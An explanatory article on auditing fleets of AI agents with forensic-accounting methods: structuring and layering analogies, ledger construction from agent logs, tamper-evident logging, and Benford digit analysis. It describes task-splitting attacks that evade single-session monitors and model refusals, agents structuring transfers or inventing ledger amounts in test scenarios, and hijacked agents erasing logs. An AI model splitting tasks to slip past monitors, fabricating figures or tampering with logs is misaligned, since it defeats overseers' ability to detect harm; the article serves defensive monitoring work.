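# Auditing fleets of AI agents with the methods of forensic accounting

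## Harm that shows only across many agent actions

Forensic accountants examine financial records for signs of fraud, theft and other crime. Many of their methods deal with schemes in which each entry looks ordinary and only the total is wrong, such as a large sum deposited in many small amounts. Companies that run many AI agents have begun to face the same problem, because agents can do harm in steps too small to warrant scrutiny individually. One response is to apply the accountants' tests to records of what agents do.

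An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code, calling software tools, sending messages and making payments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that an agent works towards a goal with little human involvement. They argue that testing before release cannot replace monitoring and audit logs afterwards. A fleet is all the agents that one auditor can observe, often many copies of the same model. A session is one continuous run of an agent, with its own inputs, actions and outputs. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, cite a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

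### What one session leaves out

A typical safety monitor is a language model that reads one session and scores how suspicious it is. This works as long as the evidence lies inside that session. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which the evidence was spread across sessions. Attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty targets around the world. A separate program split the operation into small jobs, such as mapping a system or checking whether credentials worked, and each job could pass for defensive security work. Anthropic identified the operation later by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

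Brown and colleagues built an attack that splits a harmful task among agents to measure how often monitoring misses it. A supervising model receives a hard exercise from Cybench, a set of hacking tests, and gives other agents narrow pieces of it, worded as ordinary engineering requests. In one run, separate agents listed the files in a folder, displayed a script and searched a recording of network traffic for readable text, and another combined the answers. The supervisor, gpt-oss-120b, solved none of the exercises alone, but solved 37 to 40% with stronger agents working under it, none of which received the whole task. At modest false-alarm rates, a monitor that read the sessions one by one caught about 20% of these attacks, though it caught practically every attack that split the task within a single session. The monitor was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025. A newer one would probably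 do better, but it still could not use evidence in somebody else's account.

Splitting a harmful task into parts also gets around the refusals that developers train into models. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) ran 1,080 trials on nine models, asking for the components of either a phishing kit or a petrol bomb. They put all the parts in one prompt, spread them over several turns of one conversation, or gave each part to a fresh session. A trial succeeded if the recombined answers earned at least half the points on a marking scheme. Average success was 18.7% with one prompt, 26% over several turns and 37.4% across sessions, though two of the nine models showed no meaningful rise. Isak and Dressman concede that the half-points threshold is a convention.

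### Structuring, layering and small-entity fraud

Structuring means splitting a large transaction or task into parts so that each stays below a limit that would trigger scrutiny. For example, US banks must report every cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government, under eCFR's *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*. Suppose a customer splits $27,000 in cash into three deposits of $9,000. If the customer makes all three on one business day and the bank knows that they belong to one person, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires the bank to add them up and file a report. If the customer makes them on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, the bank doesn't have to add them up. The customer has still broken the law if the purpose was to avoid the report. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling from the Treasury unit that collects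 these reports, treats deposits spread over several days as one of the two basic forms of structuring.

A pattern of actions is a reason to investigate, but establishing its purpose is harder and requires other evidence. *Appendix G* of the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners warns that a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday may have done nothing wrong, and tells the bank to review the account's history before deciding.

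The $10,000 limit dates from 1970 and had not changed by mid-September 2026. MLex's *US Senate Republicans propose raising Bank Secrecy Act reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a bill that would raise it to $30,000. In July 2026 FinCEN's director said that the Treasury might raise the limit, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026), but a related rule proposal did not include the change. The Treasury was still considering it on 15 September, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). But certain money-services businesses in eight counties of Texas and New Mexico must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until 1 March 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026).

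Layering means passing money or work through a chain of intermediaries so that its origin or purpose is hard to trace. In a hypothetical example, a thief moves $60,000 from a victim's account to an accomplice, who sends half to each of two friends. A week later both friends pay a small company, and the company pays the thief a consulting fee. The thief's bank has a record only of a company paying a consultant. *AMLNet* (2025), a program that generates artificial laundering data, builds its simpler cases similarly, with two or three layers of transfers and the money split among two or three accounts.

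Small-entity fraud is fraud spread over many small companies, vendors or accounts, each too minor to draw attention. For example, one person might own forty cleaning firms that each bill a hospital group $2,400 a month for work nobody did. No invoice would be large enough for a manager to question, but the owner would collect $96,000 a month. An investigator cannot rely on a federal register to identify the owner, since U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* announces a final rule that exempts US companies from reporting their owners to FinCEN. The investigator has to connect the firms through shared addresses, bank accounts or wording.

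Agents that handle money can do all this with financial transactions. *FinVault* (2026), a set of safety tests for financial agents, includes a scenario in which an agent splits a large remittance into smaller transfers to stay under reporting thresholds, and another in which it relabels a related borrower as independent so that a loan goes through. More often, agents split or pass along work instead of money, and the limit may be a spending cap, a quota of records per query or the score at which a monitor raises an alarm.

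| Pattern | With money | With agents | Basis of the agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structuring | $27,000 in cash, paid in as three deposits of $9,000 | A hacking task cut into requests that each look like routine engineering | Test attack by Brown and colleagues |
| Layering | Stolen money that returns as a consulting fee after three transfers | An agent rewords a task and passes it to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third; the third never receives the purpose | Constructed |
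| Small-entity fraud | Forty firms with one owner, each billing $2,400 a month | Three hundred accounts run by one actor, each making a few harmless-looking requests a week | Constructed |

### Where a hidden pattern comes from

The same pattern in the logs can have different causes, and the cause decides which test has a chance of working.

Researchers have studied misuse by outside users more than any other case. In this case, a customer of the company that provides the agents spreads a harmful project over many sessions or accounts. The auditor can usually trust the logs, because the provider keeps them and the attacker cannot edit them. The difficulty is deciding which actions to attribute to a single entity, which could be an agent, an account, a customer, or several accounts run by one actor. Once auditors have identified the right entity, adding up its actions may be enough to reveal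 the harm. Useful tests therefore look for accounts run by the same actor and for totals that no single session reveals.

An operator, the company or person who deploys the agents, may also want to hide what the agents do. For example, a lender might promise its regulator a human review of every loan above $50,000, then instruct its agents to write two loans of $30,000 instead of one of $60,000. The operator knows the limits, chooses the instructions and often keeps the logs, so an auditor has to check whether the records are complete and the numbers genuine. This makes it more important to test for split transactions and invented figures, and to compare the logs with records the operator does not control, such as bank statements. Even after identifying the agent at fault, an auditor may be unable to trace it to an accountable person or firm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)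 lists this as a separate risk and names shared credentials as one cause.

The remaining source is an unintended tendency shared by copies of one model. Suppose an insurer runs 500 copies of a claims agent, each settling 40 claims a week, and every copy settles about $60 too low. On one claim, $60 is well within the range of reasonable judgment, but over 20,000 claims it comes to $1.2 million a week. Comparing each agent with its peers is a good way to find a rogue employee or a single hijacked account, but it misses this error because all the agents share it. The auditor needs to compare the fleet's settlements with those of human adjusters or a different model, or test the fleet on a sample of claims whose correct value is known. The low settlements also have no purpose behind them, whereas the legal definition of structuring requires one.

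*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a related problem, in which agents adapt to each other and their shared vocabulary and conventions gradually stop matching the facts. An investigator would find no original mistake. Such problems are harder to notice when separate teams monitor different groups of agents. In an illustration from *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), general support agents resolve 84% of cases alone and account-management agents resolve 69%. Each figure is normal for its group, so both monitoring teams report nothing unusual, and no system compares the two.

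### Four measures of a test

Whatever the source, an audit test produces alerts, which are cases to review and not yet findings of wrongdoing. Four numbers describe how good the alerts are. The table shows a hypothetical audit of 1,000 accounts.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

- The base rate is the share of all cases that really are harmful: 20 of 1,000, or 2%.
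- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the test flags: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Recall is the share of harmful cases that the test flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are harmful: 15 of 64, or about 23%.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. This test flags only one in twenty harmless accounts, but more than three quarters of its alerts are false because harmless accounts far outnumber harmful ones. The share of false alerts rises as harm becomes rarer.

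Precision and recall can also differ widely. In Isak and Dressman's experiment, a detector that judged each session separately had a precision of 96.2% and a recall of 44.6%, so nearly everything it flagged was a real attack, but it missed more than half of the attacks. Adding up what each user had obtained across sessions raised recall to 75%. The precision figure may overstate how well the detector would do on live traffic, because Isak and Dressman balanced their 336 test scenarios between attacks and harmless use, and attacks make up a much smaller share of live traffic.

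Brown and colleagues measure recall over whole campaigns, counting a campaign as caught if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, but they measure false positives over single conversations. A customer who holds hundreds of harmless conversations a month can therefore be far more likely to face at least one false alarm that month than the quoted rate suggests.

### The state of the evidence

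Finance has decades of experience with these patterns. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025), a paper on structuring through many helpers, cites work on the practice from as far back as 1989. FFIEC calls structuring one of the suspected crimes that banks report most often. Statisticians have also applied digit tests to trade data. In *Robust inference under Benford's law*, Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) design tests to detect traders who know which digits an auditor expects and invent figures to match.

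However, a method's long use does not show how accurate it is. Banks filed about 21.5 million cash reports in 2025, according to a letter from US lawmakers that Orrick (2026) summarizes. The letter also cites a 2024 finding from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports. The lawmakers want higher thresholds and chose figures that support their case, but even without that bias, a count of filings would not measure precision or recall.

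The direct evidence for AI systems is much more recent. The 2025 attack on thirty targets shows that the problem is real. Studies of monitors that look across sessions or accounts, such as those by Brown and colleagues and by Isak and Dressman, date from 2026 and test the monitors on staged attacks mixed with harmless records. Both teams found that monitors catch more attacks when they look across sessions. But Brown and colleagues found that this advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of harm and assumed that the attacker stays on one account.

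Neither team used an accountant's test. Their monitors use a language model to read what agents and users wrote, whereas digit analysis and tests for structuring work on amounts, counts and times. No published study appears to have run either test on agent logs; searches of preprints up to late 2026 found none. Wang and colleagues review 90 studies of how to record, organize and analyze such logs, but their heading "log structuring" refers to putting records into a uniform format, not to evading a limit. For now, the case for using digit analysis and structuring tests on a fleet rests on the analogy with finance and on constructed examples.

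## Turning agent logs into a ledger

Accountants' tests add up, count and compare entries, so they need a table. Agent logs contain prompts, model replies, tool calls, errors and approvals, often in several files. The auditor's first task is to turn these records into a ledger, a table with one row per agent action.

### What each row needs

Leaving out any of the fields below disables at least one test.

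| Field | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Time | Finding a task split over several hours or days |
| Agent | Comparing an agent with others that do similar work |
| Model version | Telling one faulty agent from a fault in every copy of a new version |
| Session | Comparing one run with the account's total |
| Account | Adding up one user's actions over many sessions |
| Customer | Adding up actions over all of a customer's accounts |
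| Tool called | Forming peer groups, since payment agents and coding agents behave differently |
| Target (the vendor, file or machine acted on) | Link analysis, such as finding forty vendors with one bank account |
| Amount or size | Digit analysis, and finding amounts just below a limit |
| Result | Separating completed payments from failed attempts |
| Parent agent (the agent that assigned the work) | Following layered work back to its origin |
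| Approval | Checking whether agents avoid the amounts that need a person's approval |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant row contains, whether the agent complied is undecidable, however many rows the log has. For example, an auditor can't use a log with no approval field to check whether a person approved every payment of $5,000 or more. The paper adds that existing tools seldom represent retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as separate steps. An agent might try to send an email, be blocked, reword the email and then get approval. A log that contained only the final email would omit the first attempt.

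The agent and account fields are useful only if they identify one agent and one user. Google has started giving each agent its own identity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. But Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that Claude acts under the organization's identity in shared chat channels, so the user fields don't show who gave the instruction.

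Suppose an agent called buyer-12 buys chairs for a dental clinic, and a person must approve any payment of $5,000 or more. The purchase produces three rows. The agent, model version, session, account, customer and parent agent are the same in all three, so the table leaves them out.

| Time | Tool called | Target | Amount | Result | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:07 | get_quote | Vendor 318 | $4,860 | Quote received | Not required |
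| 09:14:31 | create_order | Vendor 318 | $4,860 | Order accepted | Not required |
| 09:15:02 | send_payment | Vendor 318 | $4,860 | Paid | Not required |

Adding up the whole amount column would give $14,580 for a purchase of $4,860, and a digit test would count the same price three times. Tests of spending should therefore use only the payment rows. A single payment of $4,860 is not suspicious, but thirty similar payments might be.

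Real logs need more work than this. Google's *BigQuery Agent Analytics plugin for ADK* documents software that writes agent activity to a database table, with one row per event instead of one per action. The row for the start of a tool call contains its arguments, such as the amount of a payment. The row for its completion contains the result, and the row for the request to the model contains the model's name. The auditor has to join these rows. The software can also write a row twice when it retries after a fault, and a duplicated payment looks just like a payment split in two. Newer versions for two programming languages attach an identifier to every row so that auditors can remove the duplicates.

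When agents from several companies collaborate, somebody has to make their records fit together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents.

### Choosing the unit

The auditor also has to decide whether to test single actions, sessions, agents, accounts or customers. In a hypothetical example, a company lets its customers' agents search a database of 30,000 business contacts and caps each session at 500 records. One customer has six accounts with one agent each. Every agent runs ten sessions a day and makes nine queries in each session, all for different records.

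| Unit | Records retrieved in a day | How it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 50 | Most queries return about 50 |
| Session | 450 | Below the cap of 500 |
| Agent or account | 4,500 | Busy accounts reach 5,000 |
| Customer | 27,000 | The next largest customer retrieved 6,000 |

The customer has copied 90% of the database in a day, but only the customer's total is unusual.

Adding up can also hide a pattern. Suppose 200 agents each decide 100 refund requests a day, and 199 of them approve ten each while one approves 60. The approval rate for the whole fleet is then 10.25% instead of 10%, a difference that is easy to miss, but the outlier is obvious when the agents are compared with each other. Running a test at several levels therefore helps, although every extra test adds false alarms. If the person copying the database had registered as six customers, even the totals for each customer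 would look normal until the auditor linked the six accounts.

Sometimes the available data determines the unit. Anthropic studied how independently agents work, using 998,481 tool calls from thousands of customers of its public API. The researchers could not reassemble these calls into sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. They could study whole sessions from Claude Code, but those were overwhelmingly software engineering. An auditor who had just single calls would see only the first row of the table above.

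### Missing and altered rows

Logging software can lose rows by accident. In the Go version of Google's plugin, events wait in a queue that holds 10,000 by default, and the software discards new events once the queue is full. An earlier fault could silently discard every row bound for a database outside the United States. In the Kotlin version, an agent keeps working if logging fails. That version also logs only the start and end of each run, so its agents would appear never to use tools. Google provides counters of lost rows for some languages, and an auditor should ask for them along with the log.

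Claude Code numbers its events in order, so a gap may indicate a missing row, much as a gap in invoice numbers may indicate a missing invoice. The numbering restarts with each new process, so the auditor has to allow for restarts. Developers can turn off logging unless an administrator has locked the setting.

A stronger check is reconciliation, matching the ledger against a record that somebody else keeps. Suppose a ledger shows 412 payments in March, totaling $186,300, and the bank statement shows 415, totaling $193,050. The auditor pairs the entries by date, amount and reference number, and finds three payments worth $6,750 that are only on the statement. Either the logging failed or someone paid outside the logged system. An entry found only in the ledger could be a failed payment, an invented one, or one that the bank processed in April. For actions that don't involve money, the outside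 record might be a network log, a mail server's list of sent messages or a cloud provider's bill. Reconciliation works only if the people and agents under audit cannot edit the outside record.

Someone may also alter rows after they are written. Nian and colleagues grade protection against this from 0 to 3. A log at level 0 has none. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder rows. At level 2, each row contains a hash of the row before it, which is a short code computed from that row's data. Editing row 50 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one stored in row 51. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed would reveal tampering.

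Someone who controls the whole log could still edit it and recalculate every hash. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a remedy called anchoring, in which the operator deposits proof of the log's state in a separate public record. An attacker who takes over an agent could also use it to erase the evidence, so the cybersecurity center of NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that agent systems cannot tamper with.

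Protecting logs against tampering adds little delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. But a signature proves only that nobody changed a row after signing it. An operator can log a false amount and sign it, so signed records still need to be reconciled.

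Reconstructing lost information works poorly. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signature in the text each agent writes. When all agent names were removed from the records, the method identified the right agent only 21.5 to 24.5% of the time, compared with at most 4.2% for the other methods they tested.

Auditors also need old rows, because some patterns take months to build up. An account that makes one relevant payment a week leaves only 26 rows in half a year, too few for most statistical tests. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a scanner that stores nothing unless it finds an incident. That is good for privacy, but the scanner loses events that matter only in combination with later ones.

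### Privacy and what the auditor has to read

A complete log may contain a customer's whole task and personal data that the agent looked up, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. Much of an audit can instead use metadata, which describes an action without including its content.

Claude Code's logs are an example of what an auditor can do with metadata alone. According to Anthropic, the logs exported by default omit the text of prompts and the details of tool calls, but include the time, session, account, model and tool, whether the call succeeded, how permission was given, and the size of its input and result in bytes. An auditor can use these fields to count actions, compare agents with their peers and look for accounts that become active at the same moments. The sizes may even be enough to notice data leaving in small pieces. But digit analysis and tests for split payments need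 the amount, and link analysis often needs the target, and the default logs omit both.

Companies can also remove too much. Google's documentation for its plugin includes a sample privacy filter that replaces every dollar amount with "xxx", which would make both tests of amounts impossible. It would be better to keep the amounts and replace names with codes, always using the same code for the same vendor so that its payments can still be grouped. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest logging the identifier and hash of each document an agent retrieves, without storing the text. An auditor can then look for a document that keeps turning up in unrelated sessions.

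Deciding whether harmless-looking requests belong to one harmful project is harder and usually requires examining their content. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, was an early attempt to do this without staff reading conversations. Claude summarizes features of each conversation, such as its topic, and Clio groups similar conversations. Claude then describes each group without private details, Clio drops groups that are too small, and analysts read the remaining descriptions. Anthropic reported finding a network of automated accounts writing search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

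Anthropic has since used such methods on agents. It used Clio to study nearly a million tool calls, and later published a privacy-preserving analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, covering October 2025 to April 2026. These summaries help show what a fleet is doing. But dropping small groups would also hide a scheme run from one or two accounts, and investigators still need records that identify accounts to find out who is behind a pattern.

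### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google sells some of this monitoring as a product, though as of September 2026 it was available only in private preview. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* explains that the service reads agents' logs after the fact, so it doesn't slow the agents down. Simple statistical models first flag unusual sessions, which a language model then examines, giving reasons for its verdict. A further layer analyzes individual tool calls. The service looks for misuse of tools and access rights, endless loops, agents that abandon their assigned role, and excessive use of computing resources.

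*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that each of the system's findings has a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions. Google Cloud's technical reference also lists a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the session is to contain a real anomaly, and references to the detectors and agent runs involved. To use the service, a company must log the content of prompts and responses as well as metadata, store the logs in the United States, and build its agents with Google's kit for Python.

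Pogorelec gives an example similar to the copied database. A user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the same tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalog. The session contains no error or explicit violation, but it is unusual. But if the user spread those calls over fifty sessions, each session might look ordinary. Google's documentation describes no step that combines activity across sessions or accounts, and it gives no false-positive rate or recall. Google plans to let customers write their own detectors and try them on past traffic, so they might be able to add some of the missing tests.

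### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, and as of December 2026 the requirement did not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An agent that orders office chairs would probably not count as high-risk.

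*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires that high-risk systems be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For other high-risk systems, the appliedAI Institute notes, the Act doesn't specify which data to record, and companies have to work it out from the system's risks and purpose. A company could therefore probably comply with a log that omits parent agents or exact amounts.

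Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organizations that use the systems. If a system is on the market before the rules take effect for it, they cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

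## Digit analysis: when the numbers in the ledger look wrong

Digit analysis checks whether the amounts in a ledger look real by testing whether their digits occur as often as they should. Its best-known form uses Benford's law, the rule that in many natural data sets the leading digit d occurs with probability log10(1 + 1/d). About 30% of such numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. People who make up figures without knowing this may spread the first digits more evenly.

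*Tools of the data detective*, a review of ways to find anomalies in psychology data, traces Benford's law to the 19th-century astronomer Simon Newcomb, who noticed the pattern in printed books of logarithms but had no data to support it. The physicist Frank Benford collected the data 57 years later.

### Where the percentages come from

Every positive number is a power of ten multiplied by a significand, a number that is at least 1 and less than 10. The significand of $4,860 is 4.86, and both start with the same digit. Benford's law follows from a single assumption, that the logarithm of the significand S is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The first digit is d when

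d ≤ S < d + 1, which is the same as log10 d ≤ log10 S < log10(d + 1).

Because log10 S is uniform, the probability that it falls in this interval is the interval's length:

P(d) = log10(d + 1) − log10 d = log10(1 + 1/d).

For a first digit of 1 the interval runs from 0 to 0.301, and for 9 it runs only from 0.954 to 1.

The assumption is often roughly true because many quantities grow by percentages. If a bill rises by 5% a year, it takes about 14 years to go from $100 to $200 but only about two to go from $900 to $1,000. Many amounts are also products, such as a price times a quantity times an exchange rate, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. When that sum varies over several whole units, its fractional part, the logarithm of the significand, is close to uniform. The argument fails if the amounts cover a narrow range, such as $2,000 to $4,999, where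 the first digit can only be 2, 3 or 4.

The table gives the percentages and a constructed example of a ledger that departs from them. The ledger contains 1,000 payments. An agent invented 250 of them, and the invented amounts start with each digit equally often.

| First digit | Benford's law | Expected count in 1,000 | Count in the constructed ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 301 | 254 |
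| 2 | 17.6% | 176 | 160 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 125 | 122 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 97 | 100 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 79 | 87 |
| 6 | 6.7% | 67 | 78 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 58 | 71 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 51 | 66 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 46 | 62 |

The same formula gives the probabilities of the first two digits if d runs from 10 to 99. About 4.1% of numbers should start with 10 and 0.4% with 99.

### Which agent data qualify

Before running the test, the auditor has to check that honest data would pass it. The numbers should span several orders of magnitude, without a cap or a few fixed values that dominate. *How Much Is Too Much?* (Cano-Rodríguez, 2025) reanalyzed Benford's own 20 data sets using seven measures of fit and found that not all of them fit well. The areas of rivers fit well on all seven measures, but molecular weights fit about as badly as a conforming data set would if 26 to 43% of it were replaced with numbers whose first digits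 were evenly spread.

Skipping this check can lead to false accusations. Cano-Rodríguez also reexamined a study of COVID-19 deaths reported by US counties. The study had found larger departures from Benford's law in Republican counties and suggested that politics had affected the reporting. But the departures there were as large as they would be if every count had been invented. Cano-Rodríguez thinks it more plausible that honest counts would not have followed the law either, because most were small and covered a narrow range. Republican counties also tend to have fewer people, which would explain why their counts fit the law worse.

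The following classification of agent data is based on the law's assumptions, not on tests of real logs.

| Quantity | Might it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to many vendors | Yes | They can range from a few dollars to hundreds of thousands |
| Sizes of files read or sent | Yes | They can range from bytes to gigabytes |
| Durations of tool calls | Yes, if few calls time out | A 30-second timeout would create a pile of 30s |
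| Tokens (word fragments) written per call | Not if there is a cap | Many calls may stop at exactly 4,096 |
| Purchases at list prices | No | The same few prices recur |
| Records requested per query | No | Agents tend to ask for round numbers such as 100 |

Even payments may not follow Benford's law. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Using Benford's Law to reveal journal entry irregularities* (2022), the accounting professor Mark Nigrini recommends the test for entries that people make by hand, such as adjustments and estimates, and advises against it for automated entries. A courier service that sells overnight delivery at $25.35 might record a million entries for that amount every day, which would produce far more numbers starting with 25 than the law predicts. A fleet that keeps buying the same supplies would have the same problem.

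For this reason, the fleet's own clean history is often a better standard than Benford's law. Suppose a fleet pays travel expenses, and a fixed daily allowance of $75 makes up a fifth of its payments. About 25% of all payments then start with 7, even if the rest follow Benford's law, and a Benford test would raise an alert every month. The auditor can instead take the expected digit shares from a past quarter in which the ledger matched the bank statement. The 7s would then raise no alert, but a jump from 4% to 8% in payments starting with 9 would. The auditor can also test capped token counts and list prices this way.

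A historical baseline also has weaknesses. If agents were already inventing amounts in the earlier quarter, the test treats those amounts as normal. The auditor also needs a new baseline whenever prices, customers or the agents' work change. And because the history is itself a sample, the auditor should use a two-sample version of the test.

### Running the test

The auditor next chooses which digits to test. Testing only the first digit requires the least data but misses a lot. If an agent inflates a bill of $3,100 by 28.5%, the result still starts with 3. A first-digit test also leaves more to review. In a set of 493,621 journal entries that Nigrini analyzed, too many amounts started with 5, and checking all of those would have meant reviewing 8.9% of the entries. Testing the first two digits showed that the excess was almost entirely in amounts starting with 50, which narrowed the check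 to 2%. But Nigrini doesn't recommend the two-digit test for fewer than 5,000 records, and an agent that makes 20 payments a day would need 250 days to produce that many.

Later digits are useful when the data cover a narrower range. *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct using Benford’s Law* suggests that first-digit tests may be more error-prone than second-digit tests when data span no more than three or four orders of magnitude. The last digits of longer numbers should be almost uniform even without a wide range, with each digit appearing about 10% of the time. Rounding and prices that end in 99 cents will distort this pattern.

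Two statistics then measure how far the digits are from what the auditor expected. For first digits, with n numbers, observed shares O and Benford shares B, they are:

chi-squared = n × the sum over all nine digits of (O − B)² / B

mean absolute deviation = the average over all nine digits of |O − B|

If the data follow Benford's law, chi-squared averages 8 and exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time. The constructed ledger above scores 24.6, so it fails this test. Its mean absolute deviation is 0.0147. Under Nigrini's widely used cutoffs, a deviation below 0.006 is close conformity, up to 0.012 is acceptable, up to 0.015 is marginally acceptable, and anything higher is nonconformity. The ledger therefore just passes this second test, although a quarter of its amounts are invented.

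The auditor should choose a test statistic before seeing the results, because different statistics can give different results on the same data. In *Investigating and preventing scientific misconduct*, one version of chi-squared flagged data with known problems, while the more usual version with eight or nine degrees of freedom did not.

A failed test doesn't show what caused the unusual digits, so the last step is to look for repeated values behind them. Nigrini did this with 189,470 invoices from an electricity company. Too many amounts started with 50, 11, 10 and 98. The company had refunded $50 deposits 6,022 times, which explained most of the 50s. Two vendors had sent 2,263 invoices for $1,153.35, and 1,010 invoices for $988.35 accounted for all the excess at 98. None of the repeats came from vendor fraud, though Nigrini notes that so many identical invoices made it easy to pay one twice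 by mistake. Nigrini also warns against deleting explained payments and running the test again, because the shares have to add up to 100% and removing one excess creates others.

Invented amounts can also leave a pattern across many values without repeating any one of them. The US healthcare company HealthSouth hid its poor results with about half a million fictitious entries a year, each under the $5,000 at which its auditors began checking. Nigrini simulated this by adding 49,000 invented amounts between $2,000 and $4,999 to the 493,621 journal entries, which came from 29 organizations. He then counted runs, which are stretches of neighboring two-digit values that all appear more often than expected, or all less often. Genuine accounting data should have about 43 runs, and 35 or fewer is a reason to look closer. The count fell from 37 in the original entries to 19 after he added the invented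 ones. The test did well here because there were many invented amounts in a narrow range, and because Nigrini knew in advance what kind of fraud to simulate. More direct tests exist for amounts that bunch below a limit.

### Too few numbers, or too many

The result depends heavily on how many numbers the auditor tests. Cano-Rodríguez calculated what share of a conforming data set someone would have to replace with numbers whose first digits are evenly spread before the expected chi-squared became significant at the 5% level.

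| Numbers tested | Share replaced |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39.1% |
| 1,000 | 13.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

Even at these levels, the test would miss the invented numbers about half the time, because the average result only just reaches the threshold. Invented numbers increase chi-squared in proportion to n and to the square of their share, so detecting a share half as large requires testing about four times as many numbers.

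In a hypothetical fleet, 1,000 agents have made 100 payments each, and honest payments follow Benford's law. If every agent invents two of its amounts, testing the agents one by one is nearly useless, because 2% is far below the 39% detection threshold for 100 payments. The tests would still flag about 50 agents by chance. A test of all 100,000 payments together would probably detect the problem, because the threshold falls to 1.4%. It would not identify any agent or payment, though every agent is equally to blame in this case.

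If 20 agents invent all their amounts and the other 980 invent none, the pooled test gives much the same result, because 2% of the payments are again invented. But testing each agent separately now works. Cano-Rodríguez found that when three quarters of the values are evenly spread, 22 values are enough to make the expected chi-squared significant. The auditor would flag nearly all 20 agents and about 49 honest ones. A lone agent that invents 30 of its 100 payments would probably escape both tests, because its share of invented payments is too small for the individual test and those 30 payments are only 0.03% of the pool.

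Testing agents in medium-sized groups can help when the agents in a group might be inventing amounts for the same reason. Suppose the 2,000 invented amounts all came from 100 agents running a new version of the model. Those amounts would make up 20% of the group's 10,000 payments, well above the 4.3% in the table, and the auditor would know which version to investigate.

Passing the test is weak evidence when there are few numbers. Cano-Rodríguez gives the example of an influential 2015 study of company accounts, which found no significant departure from Benford's law in 86% of annual statements and concluded that most statements conformed. But the statements contained only 125 numbers on average, and one could have passed with more than a third of its numbers replaced.

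With a very large ledger, though, almost any departure is statistically significant. Cano-Rodríguez analyzed 980,190 expenses from Oklahoma. Their chi-squared is 978, more than 60 times the threshold, although the departure is equivalent to replacing only about 5% of the values. A large fleet could fail the test just because many vendors charge round prices. The auditor should therefore report how large a departure is as well as whether it is significant.

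Fixed cutoffs for the mean absolute deviation are too strict for small samples and too lenient for large ones. In Cano-Rodríguez's simulations, samples of 100 numbers with only 1% replaced had an average deviation of 0.0235, above Nigrini's limit of 0.015, so most honest agents with 100 payments would fail. With 5,000 or more numbers, a data set with 20 to 25% replaced could still count as acceptable.

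### Do numbers invented by a language model fail?

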